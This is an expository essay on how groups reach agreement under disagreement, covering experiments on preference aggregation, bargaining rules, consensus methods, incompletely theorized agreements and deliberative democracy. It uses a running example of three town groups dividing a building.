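Even when people are honest, an agreement doesn't show whether they have changed their minds or only compromised. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak designed an experiment that helps to distinguish the two in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*.

Of the 172 student participants, 130 worked in groups of five. Neither of the two tasks had a right answer. In one, a group received a gift of tokens from another participant and decided how many to send back. In the other, it made ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one.

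Before each discussion, every member privately stated what she thought the group should choose. She had a reason to be honest, because there was a 50% chance that one member's private choice would apply to the whole group instead of the joint decision. The five members then talked in a room by themselves and decided in any way they liked. Each group made two gift decisions and one lottery decision before the experimenters moved its members into new groups. Each student worked in three groups.

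The researchers ranked the five private choices in each group from lowest to highest and estimated how strongly each affected the joint decision. The lowest choice was the least generous gift or the fewest safe lotteries.

| Position of the private choice | Weight in gift decisions | Weight in lottery decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second lowest | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.32 |
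| Second highest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The weights in each column add up to about 1, so they are roughly shares of influence. In the gift decisions, the three members nearest the middle had nearly all the influence. In the lottery decisions, the most cautious member also had some influence, possibly because it is easier to argue for caution. In both kinds of decision, the groups didn't simply average everyone's views or follow the middle member.

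A member's position in the group explained more of the gap between her choice and the group's than personal characteristics such as persuasiveness did. Ambrus and colleagues could separate the two because the students changed groups, which let them compare the same person in different positions.

To test whether members had been persuaded, the researchers checked what they chose privately the next time. Those who had only compromised should have returned to their earlier views. In the lottery task, members' private choices moved about 39% of the way towards the previous group's decision, even though they were now in a new group. Those who had been the most cautious moved 57% of the way and the least cautious 31%, while the others showed no clear movement.

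The evidence from the gift task is weaker. While the same five people stayed together, private choices moved about 18% of the way towards the group's previous decision. When members were compared by position, only the least generous showed any sign of moving. After changing groups, they didn't move any further or go back to their old views.

Ambrus and colleagues conclude that the discussions involved both compromise and persuasion. Some of the apparent persuasion could be chance, however, because people who make an unusually cautious choice once often make a more typical one next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A comparison with students who repeated the same choices without discussion would help rule this out.

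The experiment also used choices with a natural order, from less to more generous or from riskier to safer. If five residents discussed how many bays to use for meetings, the one who wanted none would probably have little influence. But the hall, the reading room and the workshop have no agreed order, so the experiment doesn't show which group would have the most influence over the choice among them.

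## When every party can accept the result

A group that has compromised without changing its mind may still accept the result, but "accept" can mean several things. For an agreement to last, four conditions matter:

- Each party does better under the agreement than it would without one.
- The agreement breaks no party's fixed commitments, meaning things it won't give up whatever it gets in return.
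- Each party regards the procedure as fair.
- Each party will still have a reason to comply later.

An agreement can meet three of these and fail the other. The study group might like a plan for the building but refuse it because a betting company would pay for the desks. The meeting group might get a good hall but resent that the council's chair settled the layout privately with the study group. A group that was happy to sign might stop complying once the other side has paid for the soundproofing.

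People who see a decision as unfair may feel less committed to it and trust the group less, according to research cited in *Unanimously Acceptable Agreements for Negotiation Teams in Unpredictable Domains* (Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues, 2016).

### The acceptable set

An option is in the acceptable set if every party would choose it over no agreement and it breaks none of their fixed commitments. This definition doesn't cover whether the option is fair, which depends on how the parties reached it, or whether they will comply with it, which depends on what happens afterwards.

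In the town's original case, the set contains only the divided building, because each single-use plan leaves some group worse off than if the building stayed locked. The divided building would still be the only plan in the set if every group scored it at 3.9, even though it would then lose every majority vote. A town that needs everyone's consent can therefore end up with a different plan from a town that votes, even if the residents' scores are the same.

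Suppose again that the study and meeting groups are dividing a floor, with the church hall as the meeting group's fallback. The meeting group scores a reading share of *x* at 1 − *x*² and the church hall at 0.4, so both groups gain from any reading share between 0 and 0.775. All three bargaining solutions are in this range, but some divisions would last better than others. If the reading room got 0.75 of the floor, the meeting group would score that division at 0.44, and a small cut in the church's rent might make it leave. It scores the Nash solution at 0.8, so the church hall would have to become twice as good to match it.

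Suppose the study group has promised a local school a desk for every exam candidate. The desks take up half the floor, so the group refuses any reading share below 0.5. The acceptable set shrinks to shares between 0.5 and 0.775, and all three bargaining solutions fall outside it. The Nash product falls steadily as the reading share rises above 0.447, so the acceptable share with the highest Nash product is 0.5.

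The town could also treat the refusal as a fallback, as if the study group gave "no agreement" a score of 0.5, and this would make a large difference.

| How the town treats the refusal | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.422 |
| As a limit on the options | 0.500 | 0.581 | 0.500 |
| As a fallback worth 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.662 |

In the second row, the egalitarian rule can't give both groups the same gain without wasting space, so it makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the study group more than it asked for, because the refusal lowers the meeting group's best possible score from 1 to 0.75.

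In the third row, the study group gains from an alternative it doesn't have, because if the talks fail, the building stays locked and the school gets no desks. The town should therefore treat the promise as a limit, though even this gives a group some reason to invent promises.

Suppose the meeting group has also committed to seating everyone who comes to its annual assembly, so it refuses any reading share above 0.45. The acceptable set is now empty, so no bargaining rule has anything to choose from, even though both groups would gain from any division between 0 and 0.775.

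The groups could still look at what their commitments are for. The school needs desks during exam season, and the assembly meets one evening a year. If the desks fold away, both groups can keep their promises on the same floor. They had described their needs as shares of the floor, but they cared about particular uses of it. If no plan lets both keep their promises, one group has to give up a commitment or the door stays locked.

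### Searching for options that nobody refuses

Some methods look directly for an option that everyone can accept. *Composite Consensus-Building Process* (Asa, Kato and Mine, 2022) defines a consensus as an acceptable compromise that nobody rejects, an idea it takes from the anthropologist David Graeber. It starts from a method called permissible meeting analysis, in which each participant ranks the options and marks the lowest one she would accept. If everyone would accept some option, the method proposes it. Otherwise, it proposes the option that requires participants to go the fewest extra places down their lists in total.

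Their worked example happens to have the same three rankings as the town's single-use plans. In the town's terms, the study group would accept the reading room or the hall, the training group would accept the workshop or the reading room, and the meeting group would accept only the hall. No plan is acceptable to all three groups. For all of them to accept the hall, the training group would have to go one place further down its ranking. Either of the other plans would require two extra places in total, so the method proposes the hall.

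But the meeting group won by being stubborn. If it had admitted that it would take a workshop over a locked door, each plan would have needed one extra place and all three would have tied. The method works well when people report their limits honestly, but it gives them a reason to hide what they would accept.

Asa and colleagues tried the method with five people who discussed seven options for nuclear power in Japan on an online platform. One option, building no new plants but allowing restarts until other sources of power are ready, was acceptable to everyone from the start. The trial therefore didn't test what happens when people's ranges of acceptable options don't overlap, so the researchers invented a second set of rankings to cover that case.

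They also applied a second method, compromise choice exploration, to the invented rankings. For every possible ranking of the options, it counts how many swaps of neighbouring options each person would need to get there from her own. It then chooses the ranking with the lowest total of the average number of swaps plus their standard deviation, and proposes that ranking's top option. The aim is to keep compromises small and spread them evenly.

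The two methods proposed different options. The table shows where each of the five imaginary people, A to E, ranked them.

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | Extra places needed | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear power by 2030 | 5th | 5th | 4th | 5th | 3rd | 2 | Permissible ranges |
| No new plants, but restarts for now | 2nd | 1st | 5th | 2nd | 6th | 3 | Equal compromise |

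Asa and colleagues warn that the permissible-range method tends to favour the majority. Because it minimises the total, it would have one person accept three more places rather than have four people accept one more each. The second method's result is hard to defend here, although they present it as fairer. B gets her favourite option and E gets her second-to-last, yet the method counts both as having made eight swaps. Most of B's swaps involve options the group won't choose. C and E had also both said they wouldn't accept the proposed option.

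The researchers suggest combining the proposals when neither wins agreement. In their example, reactors could restart, with an emphasis on safety, until alternatives are ready, with the aim of ending nuclear power by 2030. This seems the most promising part of the process, since a new option may suit people whose ranges don't overlap on the old ones. But the people in this case were imaginary, so nobody could say whether they would accept it.

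#### Teams that need everyone's consent

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues designed a protocol for teams whose members have to agree among themselves while negotiating with somebody else. In their example, four travellers are booking rooms at a hotel. They all want a low price and a low cancellation fee, but they have different preferences about meals, rooms, payment, the view and a free extra. The last five issues can be combined in 4,200 ways.

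1. Each traveller privately tells a mediator which combinations she could never accept, even at the best price and fee.
2. The mediator removes every combination that anyone has listed.
3. The travellers propose combinations from the rest and choose one by a Borda count.
4. They set the price and fee so as to meet whatever needs the combination leaves unmet, and send the offer to the hotel.
5. If the hotel makes a counter-offer, the team accepts it only if every member votes for it.

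If the travellers never vote for a deal below their own minimum, any agreement they reach will be acceptable to all of them, but the protocol doesn't guarantee they will reach one. The researchers tested it on simulated teams that scored deals from 0 to 1. The table shows the results against the toughest opponent, a program that conceded very little.

| Each member's minimum score | Members' preferences | Combinations removed | Talks that succeeded |
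|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Similar | 23.8% | 100% |
| 0.50 | Average | 34.2% | 100% |
| 0.50 | Dissimilar | 72.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.65 | Similar | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| 0.65 | Average | 81.8% | 74.2% |
| 0.65 | Dissimilar | 90.8% | 18.3% |

High minimums did little harm when a team's members wanted similar things. When they wanted different things, the same minimums left the team few combinations to offer, and most talks failed. Against three opponents that were more flexible, all the talks succeeded, and teams with higher minimums got better deals. A group that doesn't know how flexible the other side is therefore takes a considerable risk by setting high minimums.

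Learning one another's preferences also helped the teams. When two teams negotiated and nobody tried to do this, half of the 160 negotiations failed. Both teams did better on average when some members used earlier offers and votes to estimate what their teammates and the other team would accept.

The town's groups would be in a similar position if they negotiated jointly with the council. They disagree about the layout, but they all want a bigger conversion budget and a lower rent. A bigger budget could pay for folding desks or a second entrance, so asking the council for more money might help the groups agree more than another argument about the layout would.

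The simulation assumes that a member's opinion of one issue never depends on how another is settled, but such dependence is important in the town. For example, the study group might accept a workshop next door only if the wall between them is thick.

### Agreeing on a plan without agreeing on its purpose

If everyone can accept a plan, they may not need to agree on why. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that courts work largely through "incompletely theorized agreements". Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. People may likewise want to protect endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine.

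In the town, the groups might agree to ban amplified sound before 6 p.m. The study group wants quiet afternoons, and most members of the meeting group are at work until then anyway. The groups could record a narrow reason for the ban, such as reducing complaints, without stating what the building is for.

This differs from agreeing on a vague principle. All the groups might sign a statement that the building should serve the whole town, but somebody would still have to write the timetable. Sunstein describes how lawmakers who disagree about regulation can do the same thing by setting up an agency and requiring its rules to be "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves the hard choices to officials who took no part in the agreement. He is more interested in agreement on particular results, and the strategy in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) is to move to something more specific whenever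 people disagree about an abstraction.

Sunstein argues that agreeing on a result without settling the deeper reasons for it suits judges, because they have many cases and little time, must go on working together, and can show respect by not attacking one another's deepest commitments unnecessarily. These reasons apply to the town's groups too. He accepts that such agreements have disadvantages and that courts sometimes need broader principles. He adds that cycles and strategic behaviour may return if each judge wants her own reasons to become part of the law. A group that insists on a full statement of reasons may therefore lose an agreement it already had.

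#### Objects that people use for different purposes

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines this kind of cooperation in the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted to study evolution and the environment. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a sugar fortune, founded the museum and contributed more than 20,000 specimens. The work also depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands and university administrators, who had their own concerns.

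Star and Griesemer conclude that "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." They attribute the museum's success partly to "boundary objects", which several groups can use for their own purposes while still recognising them as the same thing. The people at the museum had different reasons to care about California's birds and mammals, but could work with the same animals and territory. Groups define a boundary object loosely when they use it together, and each group defines it more tightly for its own work.

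A shared booking calendar could do this for the town. The study group would use it to find quiet hours, and the meeting group would use it to see when the hall was free. Neither would have to accept the other's view of what the building is for, as long as both read the entries the same way.

That last condition takes work. The other part of Star and Griesemer's explanation is standardized methods. Grinnell wrote precise instructions for collecting and recording specimens, so that people with different aims could still produce records he could use. The town would need similar rules about what counts as a booking, how late someone can cancel and who puts the chairs away. Star later complained in *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l’origine d’un concept* that people who used her idea concentrated on the freedom to interpret an object differently and paid too little attention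 to the rest of the model. She also warned that the idea isn't useful at every scale.

The museum is one successful case, and Alexander's money probably helped. Still, it shows that people with different purposes can work together for decades without resolving their disagreement about what the work is for.

#### When the purpose comes back

An agreement that leaves the purpose open works until the groups face a question it doesn't answer. Suppose a brass band asks to rehearse on the ground floor on Saturday afternoons. The band doesn't use amplifiers, so the rule about sound doesn't cover it. Sunstein thinks people often handle new cases by analogy, and the groups could try this. But the meeting group may compare the band to a choir that already sings there, while the study group compares it to a noisy workshop. To decide which comparison is better, they would have to discuss what the quiet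 was for.

Budget cuts raise the same problem. If the town can afford to heat the building for only half the week, the groups have to decide which activities matter most. New members can raise it too, since a resident who joins next year never agreed to leave the question unsettled. And if the council asks after three years whether the conversion has succeeded, the groups will need some standard of success.

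The groups can prepare for some of this by agreeing on narrow rules in advance, such as cutting every group's hours by the same fraction if money runs short. They can also add to their agreement as they learn. In *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Berg (2019) argues that a society can make progress over time through incompletely theorized agreements, even if its members disagree about how to make progress. A town could do the same by making a few small decisions a year, though the conversion itself would be harder to undo.

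### Disagreement about the rule

The study and meeting groups might agree to use a bargaining rule to divide the floor but disagree about which one. With the church hall available, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the reading room 0.479 of the floor and the egalitarian rule gives it 0.422. The study group might argue that each side should get the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, while the meeting group might argue that both should gain the same amount. Each side prefers the principle that gives it more space, but both may be sincere.

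Both groups can accept either division, so it would be a pity to lose the building over the difference. Suppose the study group can accept 0.422 now or hold out for 0.479 and risk ending the talks. Holding out makes sense only if the risk is below 1 − 0.422/0.479, or about 12%. The meeting group would score 0.822 under its preferred rule and 0.771 under the other. Its church hall is worth 0.4, so its limit is also about 12%.

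*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in artificial agents. It describes a game in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they choose differently, both get a payoff of 0.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
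| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow the same coin toss, on average | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the highest total should choose Bach, someone who cares most about the worse-off player should choose Stravinsky, and someone who maximises the Nash product should suggest the coin toss. If the players stick to different principles, both may end up with nothing, even though each principle is reasonable.

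Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together. Some agents aimed for the highest total score, and others also tried to avoid inequality. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the concert game, they did slightly worse when they shared an aim and much worse when their aims differed.

In a more complicated game, where agents collected coins on a grid, some agents treated a partner's attempt at a fairer result as cheating and punished it. People can make the same mistake. If the study group sees the meeting group's case for equal gains as greed, it may retaliate instead of discussing the rule.

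The researchers then designed agents that could accept more than one principle. When such an agent noticed that its partner was following a different one, it chose again at random from those it accepted. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents accepted no principle in common. But an agent that accepted both principles was easy to exploit, because it always ended up following its partner's principle if the partner accepted only one. If the study group accepts either rule and the meeting group accepts only the egalitarian one, the study group will get 0.422 of the floor.

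These agents knew each other's rewards and couldn't discuss their principles. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might deliberate about the axioms behind different bargaining solutions. The town's groups can already do this, and they may find it easier before they know which rule will favour them.

Suppose they choose a rule before either looks for a fallback, and each is equally likely to be the one that finds a fallback worth 0.4. The table shows their average scores.

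| Rule | Study group | Meeting group |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.587 | 0.637 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.605 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | 0.603 | 0.603 |

Both groups now prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to the egalitarian one, so their original disagreement disappears. They would still disagree if someone proposed the Nash rule, which is best for the meeting group and worst for the study group, but each would have only about 0.02 at stake, compared with more than 0.05 before. They would have to choose before the meeting group finds its church hall, because after that the meeting group does better under the egalitarian rule and has no reason to give it up.

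## How bargaining fits with deliberative democracy

Suppose the three groups bargain and sign an agreement for the divided building. Some political theorists would still ask what reason the town could give a resident who has to live with the result. The town could tell her that the groups made a deal. That explains how the decision was made, but she could fairly reply that it doesn't show why she should accept it.

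Deliberative democrats think a binding decision gets its legitimacy from the reasons its supporters give the people it binds. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson say these reasons should appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation can't reasonably reject. Everyone bound by the decision must also be able to understand the reasons, so nobody can rest a case only on divine revelation. The decision binds people for a while but stays open to challenge.

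Gutmann and Thompson allow groups to bargain if somebody justifies the use of bargaining at some point in a deliberative process. They reject settling moral conflicts by bargaining power alone, because people who only assert their power haven't given the losers a reason for the decision. They point out that nobody seriously proposed using logrolling, in which legislators trade votes on different bills, to decide whether to invade Iraq.

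They also argue, on practical grounds, that people will more readily accept a hard choice that goes against them, such as who receives a scarce organ, if officials weighed every claim on its merits. They add that people are more likely to take a broad view when they exchange moral reasons than when only power counts. Both claims are plausible, but the support for them here is mostly an appeal to common experience. Muldoon, by contrast, thinks minorities do better in a bargain than in a debate whose terms the majority has set.

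### Why early deliberative democrats distrusted bargaining

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas played a leading part in reviving the idea of deliberation. His "discourse principle" (Habermas 1998) says roughly that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion in which people test the norm by giving reasons.

Political theorist Jane Mansbridge's *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* traces Habermas's early hostility to bargaining to an older European tradition. In a 1962 book, Habermas described an eighteenth-century public that met in places like coffee houses to argue about matters of common concern. He thought this public declined when the press and, presumably, a wider franchise brought in people with conflicting interests. In his view, groups then bargained over laws under pressure, and nobody could defend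 the results as true or right. He approvingly quoted the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who held that law expresses reason and not anyone's will. The philosopher Hannah Arendt went further and compared voters who press their private interests on their representatives to blackmailers.

But Habermas himself noted that the people in the coffee houses shared a class interest. They could leave bargaining out of politics partly because they had little to bargain about, so they are a poor model for the town's three groups.

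By 1976 he had conceded that politics includes strategic action, meaning action aimed at winning. According to Mansbridge, though, he has never called it legitimate. In his view, people create legitimate power by forming shared convictions without coercion, and strategic actors then compete for that power.

In *Predicaments of Communication, Argument, and Power*, Goodnight distinguishes Habermas's norms for bargaining from those for moral argument and for "ethical-political" argument, in which members of a community work out how they want to live together. Deciding what the building is for seems closest to ethical-political argument, while dividing up its rooms looks more like bargaining.

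The discourse principle suggests how bargaining could be fair on this view. A deal that one side accepts under pressure isn't a shared conviction, but the rules of bargaining are norms, and the people they affect can discuss them first. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010), in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*, list the conditions for such a discussion that Habermas takes from the philosopher Joshua Cohen:

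- Nobody who is able to speak and act may be excluded.
- Everyone has the same chance to make claims, question them and express their needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.
- Anyone may question the topic, or the rules of the discussion and how people apply them.
- The discussion is public.

If the town had to justify its bargaining rules in a discussion like this, teenagers could object before the other residents agreed to keep them out of the building. The council's chair couldn't settle the layout in private. The study group could also ask why the meeting group should get more of the floor just because it can afford a church hall. The answer could matter more than which of the three bargaining solutions the town chose.

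### Two types of deliberation

Later theorists relaxed Habermas's original standard in so many ways that "deliberation" came to cover very different things. Bächtiger and colleagues distinguish two ideal types of deliberation and note that most actual theories fall between them.

| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | The process of discussion | Institutions and outcomes |
| How people communicate | Reasoned argument, in which they yield to the better case | Any form, including rhetoric, emotion and storytelling |
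| Sincerity | Required | Relaxed or dropped |
| Result | Consensus based on reasons | Usually left open, but may include more orderly preferences or meta-consensus |

Type I deliberation excludes threats, deception and mere expressions of self-interest. In the town, a member of the study group would have to give sincere reasons why quiet study is a good use of a public building, and be willing to change her mind. Under Type II, she could instead describe trying to revise for an exam in a flat with four younger brothers.

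Critics such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argue that Type I favours people with the education and confidence to argue in a detached way. A trainee who has never spoken at a meeting might have a strong case and present it badly. But if Type II counts every form of influence as deliberation, a theorist may have no way to exclude manipulation. Bächtiger and colleagues say that Habermas himself eventually moved towards Type II.

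Researchers have tried to measure Type I deliberation with the Discourse Quality Index, whose seven indicators include whether speakers give reasons, whether they appeal to the common good or to their own group's interests, and whether they propose compromises. Suppose the study group offers the meeting group the evenings in return for a quiet ground floor, and says only that its members need quiet. The offer would score well as a mediating proposal but poorly as an appeal to the common good. A negotiator can therefore earn some points even on a measure built on Habermas's standard.

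The index leaves out sincerity because researchers can't observe what speakers really think. Negotiators have the same problem, because the study group can't easily tell whether the meeting group wants the evenings or is pretending to. A town that made sincerity a condition of legitimacy would therefore struggle to check whether negotiators were sincere.

### Letting self-interest in

Mansbridge rejects the older tradition's ban on self-interest. She argues that a decision supposedly made for the common good isn't legitimate if the people who made it ignored conflicting interests. If nobody may say "this would be bad for us", people can't learn what others stand to lose and will struggle to reach even a partly fair settlement. She also expects decisions to last longer when people understand their interests well.

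She defines "interests" as what people would prefer if they had all the relevant information, including information about one another. This definition suits disputes about purpose because it can include concern for the common good, so a resident who would never use the reading room can still have an interest in it.

Mansbridge thinks people should judge deliberation partly by whether it clarifies their conflicts as well as their common ground. They should then settle any remaining conflict by negotiation or a vote. In the town, a discussion would have succeeded in one way if the study group had come away understanding exactly why the trainees can't clear a hall every night, even if nobody had changed sides.

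Mansbridge and several co-authors developed the position in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010). *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct* (Fuerstein 2014) lists four processes that Mansbridge and her co-authors accept alongside the classic Habermasian model.

| Process | How it might look in the town |
|---|---|
| Convergence | After talking, the groups come to favour the same plan |
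| Incompletely theorized agreement | The groups ban amplified sound before 6 p.m. without agreeing on a deeper reason |
| Integrative negotiation | The study group takes the ground floor and the meeting group takes the evenings |
| Fully cooperative distributive negotiation | The groups divide the floor in a way that all of them consider fair |

In the last process, the parties start with conflicting interests, discuss those interests and the relevant principles of fairness, and then adopt a division that everyone considers fair. They are still negotiating over who gets what, but none of them uses threats to get a larger share.

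They exclude threats and other uses of coercive power from deliberation because each of the four processes ends in genuine agreement that the outcome is right or fair. Someone who gives in to a threat may think the terms are outrageous. If the study group threatened to tie up the building in court for years, the meeting group might give up half its space without accepting any reason for doing so.

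On this account, ordinary bargaining and majority voting are not deliberation, but they can still have a proper place in a democracy. Mansbridge considers majority rule legitimate even though it involves some coercion, since the losers must obey. Her position is therefore closer to Gutmann and Thompson's than it first appears. Both allow a town to bargain, but Mansbridge counts more of the negotiation as deliberation and is much more willing to let people argue for their own interests.

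It can be hard to tell a threat from a piece of information. When the meeting group mentions its church hall, it may only be describing its situation, but the remark still puts pressure on the study group, and a ban on threats doesn't remove that pressure. In a fully cooperative negotiation, the groups would also have to decide whether the hall should affect the division. They might agree that it shouldn't, because the meeting group did nothing to deserve a rich neighbour. Or they might decide that it should count in the study group's favour, because the meeting group already has somewhere else to go. The standard bargaining rules can't produce this second answer, because under them a better fallback never reduces a party's share.

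### A moral conflict or something to split?

If a dispute about purpose had to be either a moral conflict that calls for reasons or a conflict of interests that people can settle by dividing what is at stake, the two sides would recommend different things. One way to tell which it is would be to imagine that the town had three identical buildings and ask whether people would still disagree. Gutmann and Thompson identify both scarcity and incompatible values as sources of moral disagreement. They note that even generous people in a society of plenty would disagree about abortion.

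If the town had three buildings, the groups could have a reading room, a hall and a workshop, and the original dispute would probably end. This suggests that much of the dispute comes from scarcity, and the groups can bargain over rooms and hours without giving up anything they believe. Some disagreement could remain, though. A resident who thought public money should never pay for job training would object to a workshop in any building. Someone who thought the old town hall had to remain a place for public debate would object to converting it, whatever else the town owned.

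The same test gives different results for other tasks. Two founders who disagree about what a clinic is for could each open their own. But a second school might not satisfy two parents who disagree about whether a school should teach creationism, because each would still object to what the other's school taught.

*The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire, 2025) identifies seven characteristics of the hardest disputes, including incompatible values, intransigence even under ideal conditions, and emotions so intense that they preclude compromise. The groups here don't fit this description because, although their purposes differ, each would rather divide the building than have it locked. They might come closer to fitting it if they spent a few years insulting each other at public meetings.

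Fuerstein distinguishes two reasons people can have for agreeing on an answer. They may agree because agreement itself is useful. For example, it doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone follows the same rule. Or they may endorse one answer because it is better than the others, as scientists do when they accept a theory. He argues that political discussion makes sense only if people have the second kind of reason. If they wanted only agreement, any answer they all accepted would do, and they would have no reason to argue about which to choose.

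In the driving example, any common rule of the road is better than none, but in the town, each single-use plan leaves one group worse off than if the building stayed locked. The groups therefore have to care which agreement they reach, but that doesn't mean there is a best one. If a donor had left the building to the town for the education of the poor, the deed would be evidence of its purpose. Without such evidence, three honest groups could weigh the same arguments for years and still each reach a different conclusion.

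Fuerstein argues that consensus, like sleep, can't be achieved by trying hard for it. He says people should aim for the best-supported view and let agreement follow. This is good advice on whether the walls will block the noise of the machines, because people who agree only to be agreeable may build the wrong wall. But he limits his argument to issues that have a right or best answer. Where the groups have no common standard for choosing, aiming for the best answer may leave them without an agreement and the door locked.

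The groups can therefore bargain over space, hours and money, but they need to give each other reasons when deciding whether each purpose deserves a place in a public building, because the study group couldn't pay the others to believe that study is worthwhile. They also need reasons to settle who has a say and whether the options a group has elsewhere should count.

### Compromise on purpose and on shares

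When two groups split the rent from a shop, each gets less money than it wanted, but that money is as useful as any other. A compromise over what a shared space is for can turn out much better or much worse than a split of money. The study and meeting groups would both prefer a well-divided floor to a coin toss for the whole floor, but they would both prefer the coin toss to a mixed building with thin walls, where the rooms may be too noisy for readers to use.

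The second difference is that a group can accept 40% of the rent without claiming that it deserves exactly 40%. But if the town adopted a statement that the building was equally for study, meetings and training, each group would have to endorse something it doesn't believe. The groups could avoid this by agreeing only on the plan, in an incompletely theorized agreement.

Gutmann and Thompson recommend an "economy of moral disagreement", which means defending a decision in a way that minimises one's differences with opponents. The study group could justify its request for a thick wall by saying that readers need quiet, instead of saying that meetings waste a good building. The group gets the same wall with either reason, but the first makes it easier for the groups to cooperate on the heating.

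People can also have principled reasons to compromise. A member of the study group might still believe that the whole building should be a reading room, but think that three groups with reasonable claims should each get something. She could give anyone in the town that reason for the settlement without accepting her opponents' view of the building. Because she would have compromised out of fairness rather than weakness, she might be less likely to reopen the question when her group grew stronger.

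Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, distinguishes three kinds of agreement that citizens can reach: consensus, compromise and "acquiescence to difference". He also allows for "deliberative disagreements". Any of these four outcomes could lead a group to divide a building in the same way.

| Result | What the groups think | What might happen if the town gets a second building |
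|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Dividing the building is the right plan | They consider dividing that one too |
| Compromise | Each prefers its own plan but accepts this one in return for what it gets | Each asks for a whole building |
| Acceptance of difference | They stop looking for a common view and let each group run its own rooms | They let each group make its own proposal |
| Deliberative disagreement | They still disagree after a serious discussion, and the council decides | They resume the argument |

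The examples are rough, but they show why recording only that the groups had "agreed" would be a mistake. A council that mistook a compromise for a consensus might later shrink the reading room, assuming the study group no longer cared much about it.

Reber's list is part of a set of 19 indicators for judging online platforms where citizens take part in politics with help from language models. Three of the indicators cover whether the organisers planned for agreement or disagreement, whether participants regard the result as legitimate, and whether they had democratic means of reaching it. The indicators are proposals and don't show how often each result occurs. Still, an organiser who plans only for consensus may press people into pretending to agree.

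### The order of discussion, bargaining and voting

Reber notes that groups can combine methods, for example by deliberating and then voting, or by deliberating again after a vote. The order matters because the result of each stage affects the next.

| Order | What the first stage passes on | What could go wrong in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, then a vote | Clearer options and sometimes more orderly rankings | The discussion settles on one dimension, and a single-use plan wins |
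| Discussion, then bargaining | Knowledge of what each group cares about most | A group reveals its priorities and the other side exploits them |
| Bargaining, then a vote | A complete package | Two groups make a deal at the third's expense |
| A vote, then bargaining | A new fallback | The winners refuse to bargain |
| A vote, then discussion | A count of who disagrees | The builders start before anyone has heard the objections |

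The third row shows a serious danger. The study and meeting groups score the hall at 4 and 10, and both prefer it to a locked door. If they agreed on it privately, they could carry a town vote by 200 to 100, although the training group scores the hall at 1. The divided building would give the two groups the same Nash product as the hall, 16, so Nash's rule wouldn't rule out this deal. The town could prevent it by requiring a majority within each group. The hall would then fail, and only the divided building, the one plan in the acceptable set, would pass.

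In the fourth row, the first vote can remove the reason to negotiate. If the residents vote only on the single-use plans and the hall wins, the meeting group has nothing to gain from bargaining. A narrower first vote would do less damage. For instance, the residents could vote on whether to bring the building into use on terms that leave no group worse off than if it stayed locked. Everyone could support that, and the groups would still have something to discuss.

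If discussion comes before bargaining, the groups could reduce the temptation to hide their priorities by first agreeing on the bargaining rule and then all revealing their priorities at once.

Bächtiger and colleagues propose judging a process by its stages. People might tell stories in one stage and make strategic offers in another, and the whole could count as "good enough" deliberation if at least one stage included real argument on the merits. For the town, that stage probably fits best before the bargaining, when the groups discuss the rules and whether each purpose deserves a place. After the deal, each group would have a strong incentive to find reasons for whatever it had won.

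Discussion is also useful after the decision. Gutmann and Thompson expect people who lost to accept a decision more readily if they have a chance to change it later. In the town, complaints in the first year could lead to a new timetable and affect what the town does with its next empty building.

### Citizens' panels on biobanks

Several panels of ordinary citizens have tried out such sequences on the subject of biobanks, which are large collections of human tissue that researchers use to study disease, often together with the donors' medical records. Purposes conflict here because protecting donors' privacy and control over their samples can get in the way of research.

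In *Case 10*, Burgess, O'Doherty and Secko describe two panels in British Columbia, Canada, in 2007 and 2009. The organisers invited each panel's 25 members at random from different demographic groups, and each panel met for four days over two weekends. The members read briefing materials, heard from experts and people with a stake in the subject, and talked in small groups and as a full panel.

According to Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, the organisers roughly matched the panel's make-up to the province's census figures, with two exceptions. They wanted the panel to hear from people whom biobanks might affect especially strongly, so they deliberately over-represented First Nations people and people with genetic or chronic disabilities, and set a minimum of two members from each group.

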